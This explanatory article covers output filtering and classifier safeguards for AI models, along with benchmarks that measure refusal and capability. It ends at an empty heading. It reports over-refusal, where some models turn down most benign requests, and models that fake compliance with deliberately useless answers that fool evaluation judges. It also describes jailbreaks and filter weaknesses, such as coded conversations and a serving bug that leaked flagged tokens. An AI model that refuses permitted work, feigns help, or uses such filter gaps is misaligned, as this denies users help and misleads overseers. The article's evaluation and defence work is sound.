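# Output filtering as a deployment control for capable AI models that do not reliably refuse

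## What is output filtering, and how does it differ from refusal?

Output filtering uses a separate system to check what an AI model writes before the user receives it. Companies that sell access to large language models (programs that generate text one token, a word or word fragment, at a time) use output filters to block material that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. They also train their models to decline requests for such material, a behaviour called refusal. Refusal and filtering both aim to keep this material from users, but they fail in different ways. A developer whose model does not refuse reliably may still release it and rely on the filter.

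Surveys of the field classify refusal and filtering separately. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 report from an AI policy research organisation, describes training as an intervention on the model and monitoring as one on the deployment, meaning the service around the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry association of AI developers, lists refusal training under one heading and content filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) under another.

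### One request, from start to finish

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers and answers over the internet. Suppose a user asks one how to make a chemical weapon.

An input filter may first check the request before the model answers. The developer decides in advance which subjects the filter looks for and how strict it is. Some filters check more than the user's own words. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can set them off. An input filter is limited because it runs before there is an answer to judge. A toxicology student and a poisoner can send the same question, and a harmful request can look ordinary. This is one reason to check the answer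 as well. *Safe responses matter* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, proposes filtering the answer to reduce over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests from legitimate users.

If the request gets through, the model either refuses or complies. Complying means trying to do what the user asked, and how well the model does it depends on its capability. The choice depends on the model's training and the wording of the conversation, with no person deciding at the time of the request, and the model can easily choose wrongly. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports experiments in which an unfiltered model answered 349 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 178 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with similar-sounding harmless ones.

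Such counts are less reliable than they look. The refusal detector in that study matched keywords, and it recorded a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. Models also refuse in part, comply indirectly, or give a safety warning and then answer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two AI judges from different model families to label such answers. The judges' measurements of over-refusal were very stable, but their labels for harmful compliance varied substantially. A published refusal rate for dangerous requests therefore depends a good deal on the grader.

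When the model complies, an output filter can still keep its answer from reaching the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter built at Anthropic that scores the answer at every token as the model writes, and stops the output once the score passes a set level. The paper reports a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, of kinds that the classifiers had not been trained on. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the whole system, with an input filter and an output filter added, stopped more than 95%. Other output filters read the question together with the answer, or read the model's internal numerical states instead of its text.

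That figure comes from the developer and applies to filters trained only for chemical weapons. General-purpose filters have done much worse. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) put OpenAI's moderation classifier on both the input and the output of a Llama model, and an automated attack method still succeeded more than half the time. The classifier also made the system reject more XSTest prompts. The presence of a filter is therefore little evidence of safety until someone has tested that filter against the specific harm.

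An output filter can flag text correctly and still fail to block it, because other software has to stop the delivery. During a public contest to break an early version of their system, Sharma and colleagues received one report of an attack that appeared to bypass the classifiers completely. In fact, an error in the serving software had let it keep delivering up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the text.

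What the user sees depends on where the request was stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers, lists three forms this can take. A request that fails the input validation checks returns an error code. A refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, like any other answer. When a classifier steps in while the answer is being streamed, the response ends with a marker that reads "refusal". That label is slightly misleading, since a model interrupted halfway through a dangerous answer was complying until the filter stopped it.

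### A trained habit and a separate part

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of declined requests or rewarding it for declining. This changes the same parameters, the billions of numbers inside the model, that hold its knowledge of chemistry and its skill at writing code. An engineer therefore can't replace refusal as a separate component. To change the model's refusal behavior lastingly, developers have to retrain it and then check what else has changed. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an open question whether such training methods can be made reliably robust.

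A filter has its own parameters or written rules, and may itself be a language model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation, with several running at once alongside the main conversation. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, call this arrangement a division of labour, in which the main model can stay broadly capable while the developer updates the filter as policies change.

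Some filters make that update very quick. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a filter model that reads the developer's written policy each time it classifies something, so the developer can change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI has a similar internal tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that this tool lets the company change safety policies in production faster than it could by retraining a classifier, and that new models often launch under stricter policies.

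Because the filter is separate from the model, developers can also test the model without it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for the model without its production safeguards, which the company says make harmful assistance much harder to obtain. Readers of such a document need to know whether a refusal rate describes the model alone or the whole service.

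Refusal and output filtering are not completely separate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, which makes a trained behaviour partly adjustable. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the text that the model reads before it answers, which changes the model's behaviour instead of filtering its output.

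### Misses, false positives and the threshold

Most filters give each answer a score, with a higher score meaning that harm is more likely. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter acts on any answer that scores at or above it. Ball and Haupt write the score of an answer *y* as *t(y)* and the threshold as *τ*, so the filter rejects the answer when *t(y)* ≥ *τ*. Because the score is only an estimate, there are four possible outcomes: the filter can reject a harmful answer, let a harmful answer through, reject a harmless answer, or let a harmless answer through.

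| | The filter acts | The filter does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer** | Correct block | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless answer** | False positive | Correct release |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a filter whose scores separate harmful from harmless text more sharply.

A developer often decides what rate of interruptions is tolerable, then measures how much the filter misses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the work of Sharma's team, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their classifiers' thresholds to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then paid people to attack the system. At a 0.1% rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would interrupt ten thousand of them, and if attackers are rare, nearly all of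 those would be harmless.

Errors cluster around the threshold, where a small mistake in the score changes the outcome. Ball and Haupt point out that a common training practice makes this worse. When developers train the main model to have fewer of its answers filtered, the model drifts toward answers that score just below the threshold, where both misses and false positives become more likely. They propose rewarding the model for answers that the filter can confidently classify as safe or unsafe. Training the model can therefore change the filter's error rates, even though a developer can replace the filter without changing the model.

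### What happens when a filter fires

At its simplest, a filter blocks the answer. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the sample response to a blocked request leaves the answer blank and gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. A filter can instead replace the answer with a stock refusal, in which case the user may not know that the model wrote anything else.

If the service has already started sending the answer, the filter has to cut it off partway. Anthropic tells programmers to discard partial answers, but a malicious customer can simply keep them. How early the filter fires therefore matters as much as whether it fires. A service can avoid the problem by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, but then the user has to wait.

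A gentler option is fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request, so a false positive lowers the quality of the reply instead of blocking it. Fallback makes sense only if the weaker model's best attempt is much less dangerous, or if that model has adequate safeguards of its own.

A flag can also go to another classifier or to a person instead of the user. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate one rather than blocking them, so its false positives use extra computing time but don't interrupt anyone. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that pages staff, who can stop the work in progress. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn a user or close an account. Human review is usually too slow to catch a single short answer, but it can detect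 a series of requests that look innocent individually.

### Why control of the serving matters

Output filtering depends on the answer passing through computers that the developer, or another company hosting the model, controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, so its answers need not pass through a company's filter. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add a filter to its own service, but not to copies that others run. OpenAI acknowledged the broader problem of controlling how people use such models when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, which is open-weight. It had not intended the model for chat, but tested its safety in chat anyway because nothing prevents people from using it that way.

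The remaining safeguards for open-weight models are trained refusals, which a skilled user can remove with further training, and the exclusion of any dangerous knowledge the developer kept out of the training data. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by less than a year. If that is still true, a filter on a hosted model keeps a capability from people who would misuse it only for a limited time, unless the developers of open models withhold the same capability.

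Filters of this sort began as content moderation. In 2022, OpenAI offered developers a free moderation classifier for material such as hate speech and sexual content. Language models built for the task followed, including Meta's Llama Guard in 2023 and Google's ShieldGemma in 2024. The narrower filters for weapons came into commercial use in 2025, when Anthropic added them to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes. By 2026, the company's newest models also had filters for cyberattacks.

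## How far do capability and refusal come apart?

An output filter matters most when a model can do dangerous work and seldom refuses to. To identify such a model, a developer has to measure capability and refusal separately, because a refusal rate gives little information about what a model can do. Some of the most capable models of 2026 are offered through services that refuse nearly every risky request, while others refuse almost none.

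It is also hard to tell where a refusal came from. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave security tasks to seven closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. Of the 5,614 refusals they recorded, 5,586 came from the provider's content filter or a fallback to another model, and 28 came from the models themselves.

### One flaw, three requests

Earlier security benchmarks mostly measured either how well models attack software or whether they refuse openly malicious requests. Saebo and colleagues measured capability and refusal on the same tasks. They collected 430 software vulnerabilities, mostly real flaws from public catalogues, and made three requests about each, or 1,290 in all.

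The model first has to find and explain a flaw in a program's code. It then has to write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, and finally an exploit, which turns the flaw into a working attack. For one old flaw in PHP, a programming language, the explanation describes faulty error handling, a proof of concept crashes the program, and a published exploit gives an attacker remote control of a server. The model starts each request afresh, so refusing one does not affect the next.

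Explaining a flaw is ordinary defensive work, but the researchers hold that every safe model should refuse to write an exploit for it. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because some only cause a crash and others are nearly finished attacks. The Task Weaponization Score is therefore based on ratings from three security experts, who judged how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving a correct, minimal answer.

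| Score | What a correct, minimal proof of concept gives an attacker | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and can be triggered, such as a crash | 99 |
| 2 | Some control over the effect, but too little to cause harm alone | 58 |
| 3 | A strong, reusable means of attack that still needs adapting | 80 |
| 4 | Unauthorised access or damage, at once or after trivial changes | 193 |

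For their main results, the researchers counted scores 1 and 2 as safe and scores 3 and 4 as risky. Including the explanations and exploits, there were 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Pairs of expert ratings matched exactly only 52.5% of the time, but 82.4% of pairs agreed on whether a request was safe or risky.

A further experiment supports the scale. Two open-weight models tried to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. At score 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 15 to 26 successes in 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro from 21 to 26. At score 3, DeepSeek rose from 14 to 17 successes in 24 tasks, and MiMo from 11 to 18.

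To measure capability, they automatically checked the results of 401 requests. They compared each explanation with a hidden answer. They ran each proof of concept or exploit against a vulnerable copy of the software and a repaired copy, and counted it as a success only if it worked on the vulnerable copy and failed on the repaired one.

### What the ten models did

Saebo and colleagues report three measures. The main one combines the share of safe requests that a model complies with and the share of risky requests that it refuses:

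refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. "Safe utility" is the share of safe requests that the model completes successfully, and "threat" is the same share for risky requests. Both count a refusal as a failure to complete the request, so they measure what a user gets from the service, which may be much less than the model could do.

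Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, so their threat scores were zero: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Defenders at the AI platform Hugging Face ran into this problem during a real attack in July 2026. Opus 5.5 refused the most, and its overall rate implies that it turned down nearly half of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Astra turned down only five of them.

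Astra had the best refusal quality, at 0.724, but a fixed rule that allowed every explanation and refused everything else would score 0.733. A model could therefore match Astra's score without being able to tell a harmless crash from a working attack. The two closed models that answered some requests for proofs of concept made that distinction poorly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused only 3.8% of the 157 safer requests and 12.8% of the 273 riskier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer requests more often than the riskier ones, at 93.0% and 75.8%.

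The three open-weight models rarely refused. Out of 1,290 requests, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek refused five and MiMo refused ten. They also had the highest scores for safe utility (62% to 68%) and threat (59% to 64%). GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4% of the risky tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 21.6%.

These threat scores do not rank the models by capability. When Opus 5.5 complied with a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8, so the service that gave the least help seems to contain the stronger model. The comparison is rough because the two services let different requests through, and Opus 5.5 never got to attempt a proof of concept or an exploit in the scored results.

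Refusal quality can also obscure differences in how models handle risky tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.554, yet Sol completed no risky tasks and Opus 4.8 completed more than a fifth of them. Opus 4.8 complied more often with both safe and risky requests, and the two effects cancelled out. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would want to see the compliance rates for safe and risky requests separately.

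Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once and give no error bars. They also selected tasks for automatic checking based on practicality rather than at random. Small differences between models may therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between attack success rates of zero and about 60%.

### Refusals by the model and by the provider

The researchers looked for refusals in two stages. They first watched for policy messages from the provider, including fallback notices, and stopped recording when one arrived. They also told each model to print a specific marker if it declined for safety reasons. Of the 28 refusals that came from the closed models themselves, GPT-6.1 Terra accounted for 14, GPT-5.6 Terra for seven, Opus 5.5 for five and Astra for two. Opus 4.8 and the two Sol models had none.

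This is good evidence that most refusals came from providers' filters, but weaker evidence that the models would have complied without them, because a filter that acts first hides the model's own response. For Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate, so this test does not show what Astra would have done without its filter.

Among the older models, Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal and GPT-5.6 Terra used about 367,000, which suggests that they were well into the work when the filter stopped them. In 12 cases they had already produced a working file. Newer services stopped sooner. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, used about 1,500 tokens on average before a refusal.

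Nearly all of Opus 5.5's recorded refusals were switches to the older Opus 5, and the researchers stopped recording at the switch. A real user might still have received a useful answer from Opus 5. Opus 5.5's 62% refusal rate on safe requests therefore measures how often that model did not complete the request itself, and may overstate how often users would go without help.

The researchers accessed MiMo, one of the open-weight models, through a hosting company whose filter produced all ten of MiMo's refusals.

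A refusal rate measured through an API, the interface that programs use to reach a hosted model, therefore describes the whole system, including any production filters. Only a test without those filters, like OpenAI's own test of Astra, measures how often the model itself refuses.

### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

The spread is even wider in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set has a benign, a borderline and a dual-use prompt, which give the model nearly the same task with a different target. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a bacterial toxin on a US list of controlled agents. Because the task barely changes, differences in refusal should reflect the danger of the target.

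Researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models in May 2026. A panel of other language models classified the answers, counting an answer as a "strict refusal" if it declined or deflected the task. The strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Kimi had the highest refusal rate on dual-use biology prompts, but it also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore score each model by Youden's *J*, its dual-use refusal rate minus its benign refusal rate. CyberDualEval calculates refusal quality the same way, and a model that refuses everything scores 0 on both measures.

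| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

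Grok separated benign from dual-use prompts best, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. A higher overall rate does not necessarily mean that a model is safer. The rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused were benign.

*J* can also be misleading, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts describe legitimate research, and the researchers acknowledge that experts would have to judge which ones a model should refuse. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that have no defensive or medical purpose and that any well-behaved model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of attempts on these. Nemotron 3 Super refused 89.3%, but only 6.8% of the dual-use prompts. A reader who thinks models should help with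 research on dangerous targets could prefer both models to Opus 4.7.

Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts on the 15 harmful prompts, and these low refusal rates cannot be justified in the same way.

Many answers fell between refusal and full compliance. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help with caveats 64.3% of the time, and nine of the 18 leading models rarely refused and often gave partial help. Nobody checked whether this help would be useful to an attacker. RefusalBench did not test whether any of the protein designs would work, so it measures refusal but not capability.

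Its results give some indication of where refusals come from. After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78, because there were so few models to compare. Of the 2,223 strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 had the same stated reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues also varied the general instructions given to five models. This changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's two models by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other three by 27 to 87 points.

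A filter outside the model would likely produce standard messages and steady rates, but a model could also learn to behave this way. The researchers therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's service as a whole, not to the models' parameters. Saebo and colleagues had more direct evidence because they recorded the providers' own messages.

### Refusal changes with the setting

Even without a filter, a model does not have one fixed refusal rate. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools. Tools are functions that let a model act, for example by changing a file or querying a database. In conversation, the models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of the requests. When told to carry out the requests with a tool, every model's refusal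 rate fell, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused at almost the same rate in conversation, 94.1% and 93.5%. With tools, Llama refused 9.6% of the requests and Gemma refused 78.0%. A developer who tested them only as chatbots would have missed the difference.

When the researchers made the tools visible but told the models to answer in prose, 35% to 88% of the drop still occurred. The general instructions still told the models to use tools, which may have contributed. With that line removed, the share was 23% to 62%. Describing the model as an agent without showing it any tools had little effect.

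The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, because part of it could come from a change in how the researchers measured compliance. They used another language model to judge the conversations, but in the tool settings they looked for calls to the relevant functions. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length before acting.

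The models' internal states still indicated that the requests were harmful. The researchers trained a simple classifier on internal states from conversations and tested whether it could separate harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models seem to have needed stronger signs of harm before they refused. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that disabling at most about 0.001% of a model's parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, while the model could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

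Context about the user can also change the results. Saebo and colleagues added ordinary statements of purpose, such as coursework or authorised testing, to 50 of their tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the statement. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but helped with fewer safe ones. Three other models barely changed. A published refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tools, instructions and context that the testers used.

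### Answers that only look harmful

Testers can also overcount compliance, because a model may seem to go along with a harmful request but give a deliberately useless answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model QwQ-32B explained how to make chemicals that do not exist.

Researchers put harmful requests to more than 80 models and made each model choose between refusing, helping and pretending to help. Many tended to pretend. The tendency was hard to predict. Grok 3 mini pretended more often than Grok 3, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The researchers found no reliable link with general capability, and comparing training stages, or models with and without reasoning, did not explain the tendency either. The test described the deceptive option and gave an example of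 it, so the results do not show how often models pretend to help in ordinary use.

In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told the models to fake harmful answers and gave the results to eight automated judges that researchers commonly use to score jailbreaks. The fakes fooled all eight, including two designed to check whether an answer was useful as well as compliant. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

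A tester who relies on such judges will count a jailbreak as successful even when the user received nothing of value. This overstates how readily the model helps with harmful requests. The same mistake can make a filter look more effective than it is, because the tester credits it with blocking text that would not have helped anyone.

The researchers had more success with activation probes, which read the model's internal states. To check that a probe detected dishonesty and not just a harmful subject, they used mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics. If a model could solve the plain version of a problem but, when told to deceive, got the harmful version wrong, they could be fairly sure it was faking. Probes identified these cases well in larger models but poorly in smaller ones. On harmful questions, they flagged more than 99% of the faked answers from three large open-weight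 models, and they flagged fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary questions. The method requires access to a model's internal states, so testers need the developer's cooperation to use it on closed models.

Security researchers can also test whether an exploit is real by running it, since a fake one fails against the vulnerable program. Saebo and colleagues did this, so their threat scores count attacks that worked. Chemistry and biology have no equally safe and quick check, so testers usually have to judge the text alone, and their compliance rates may include many convincing but wrong answers.

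## How does an output filter decide?

Developers usually train an output filter on examples of harmful and harmless text. Anthropic has documented its own filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, in detail. They are named after their "constitution", a set of written rules about which subjects to block and which to allow. The first generation (Sharma et al., January 2025) checks the request and the answer separately. The second (Cunningham et al., January 2026) judges them together and begins with an activation probe.

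### From written rules to training examples

Sharma's team published the rules for a version of the filter that covers only chemical weapons. The harmful subjects include acquiring, producing and delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also include evading export controls and suppliers' checks on orders.

A much longer list covers harmless subjects. Some are ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products, or everyday tasks, such as writing a film review. Others are serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, including counterfeiting money and creating ransomware. These count as harmless because this filter should react only to chemical weapons, and Anthropic has to deal with ransomware by other means.

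The team uses the rules to produce training examples. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse, writes requests on all the listed subjects, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. The team also makes altered copies by translating the examples, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. They then add ordinary requests and answers, which came from contractors and not from Anthropic's users.

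The harmless examples also help the filter catch harmful text. When the team compared classifiers trained with and without the examples made from the harmless list, the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. The likely reason is that if a classifier gives ordinary chemistry high scores, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid constant false positives, which lets more harmful text through.

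Extra training did not always help. The team left automatically generated attacks out of this version because the supposedly benign examples that came with them were too similar to the forbidden subjects. They also got better results by starting from a language model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. An assistant may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

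### Scoring an unfinished answer

Training a classifier to score an answer at every token, while the model is still writing, is awkward because the labels describe complete answers. A harmful answer may open with several harmless paragraphs, and nobody has marked the token where the danger starts. Sharma's team trained the output classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a quantity called the loss:

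loss = *λ* × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens *t* of (error in *pₜ*)

Here *pₜ* is the predicted probability of harm after token *t*. The parameter *λ* controls the weight of the first term, which trains the classifier to keep predicting ordinary text, to prevent overfitting.

In use, one high score is enough to stop the answer, and later low scores cannot undo that. The team therefore changed the meaning of *pₜ* gradually during training, from the current score to the highest score so far:

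*pₜ* = (1 − *ω*) × (score at token *t*) + *ω* × (highest score up to token *t*)

The value of *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using the highest score from the beginning would match the filter's real task more closely, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token contributes to each correction.

A filter can detect a harmful answer and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each one that the output classifier would have blocked, at the token where it would have fired. A language model judged the text before the cut to be already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. The two classifiers failed to block another 3.3% of the attempts.

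In the team's tests, classifiers were more accurate when they gave their verdict as a word, the way a language model normally produces text, than when an added layer produced a number. The team used the word format for the input classifier but accepted the numerical layer's lower accuracy for the output classifier, because that layer made it simpler to score the output at every token.

Some other filters look for the first point at which an answer becomes unsafe. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, says that the developers of one such filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream, obtained their labels by having a model continue each partial answer several times and measuring how often the result was unsafe. This method requires a lot of computing. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which instead forecasts the risk of what is likely to come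 next. On one streaming test, StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the unsafe answers, while a strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size missed 7.9%.

### Judging the answer with the conversation

The first-generation output classifier received only the answer. If the user and the model had agreed on a code earlier in the conversation, the answer could look harmless or make no sense. Sharma's team tried to prevent this by training the input classifier to block requests that set up a code. When the input classifier missed such a request, the output classifier lacked the information to decode the answer.

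Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier and, in the system they tested, also dropped the separate output classifier. The exchange classifier first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking the whole conversation into account. The team needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too.

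In tests with paid attackers, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the earlier pair. It cost about 50% more to run because a larger model read the answers.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing time. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the other, which was about three times as large.

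The first classifier can use a low threshold because it does not block anything itself. A miss at this stage is more serious than a false positive, because only flagged conversations go to the second classifier. The team therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their internal tests.

A cascade can also sort conversations by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first check for biological risks determines whether the content relates to biology. Anthropic's first check looks for attempted jailbreaks. Recognizing a subject is probably easier than recognizing a jailbreak attempt, but a subject filter sends many more legitimate biology questions to the second stage.

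The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute threefold even without a cascade. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed every conversation. Further savings depended on making the first stage much more efficient.

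### How the probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The model needs these internal states to choose its next word, so a probe can read them at almost no extra cost. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*sₜ* = *W* · *hₜ* + *b*

*pₜ* = *σ*(*sₜ*)

In these formulas, *hₜ* is the list of internal numbers at token *t*, *W* is the list of learned weights, and *b* is a learned constant. The raw score *sₜ* can be any positive or negative number. The function *σ*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5.

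Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed for probes and separate classifiers, using Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

**Averaging over a window.** A single word can produce a high score by accident. During training, the team therefore averages the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

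*aₜ* = (*sₜ* + *sₜ*₋₁ + … + *sₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens each score −4 and one scores 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. A single high score therefore has little effect, while a run of them would still raise the average. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

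On live traffic, the probe uses an exponential moving average of its scores. At each token, it combines the new score with the previous average, so older scores gradually lose influence. The system stores only one number per conversation, whereas a fixed window would require the last 16 scores.

**Weighting the errors.** The probe has the same difficulty with labels as the earlier output classifier. Imagine two answers with the same harmless introduction, one of which goes on to describe a weapon. One answer has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% throughout the introduction. The team avoids this by giving some tokens more weight than others:

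loss = sum over *t* of *wₜ* × error(label, *σ*(*aₜ*))

*wₜ* = exp(*aₜ* / *T*) / sum over all tokens *k* of exp(*aₖ* / *T*)

The error is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The weights *wₜ* add up to 1, and tokens with higher scores receive more weight. *T* controls how strong this effect is, and the team used *T* = 1. At this value, a token with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average score of −4.

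The probe can treat the introduction to a harmful answer as harmless without a penalty, because tokens with low scores hardly affect training. Training strongly corrects a high score on any token in a harmless answer, because that token receives most of the weight. This suits a live filter, where one false alarm can block the rest of an answer.

The team tested these choices on about 7,000 recorded conversations in which people had tried to obtain weapons information. A probe that used all the layers let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Using fewer layers, or leaving out the averaging or the weights, made it less effective. The probe outperformed the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attackers had not designed these attempts to defeat the probe, so the test was easier than a live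 one.

The SingProbe report criticises the weighting method because the probe's scores are nearly random at the start of training, so a token can receive a large weight by chance and distort what the probe learns. Ant Group's version begins by weighting all tokens almost equally and shifts weight toward high-scoring tokens only once the scores have spread out.

### Combining the two scores

In the second-generation system that Anthropic built for production, the probe reads every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. If the probe's score stays below the first threshold, the conversation continues without another check. Otherwise, the system combines the raw scores:

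*final score* = 0.55 × *probe score* + 0.45 × *classifier score*

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.15, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. If both scores are moderately high, the final score is also high.

Keeping the probe's score in the calculation helps because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts, the probe and the text classifier agreed less often than two text classifiers did, even though all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

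The researchers chose the best weights for these comparisons using the same data they reported results on, which can make a combination look better than it is. This probably had little effect, since equal weights performed almost as well.

### Setting the threshold

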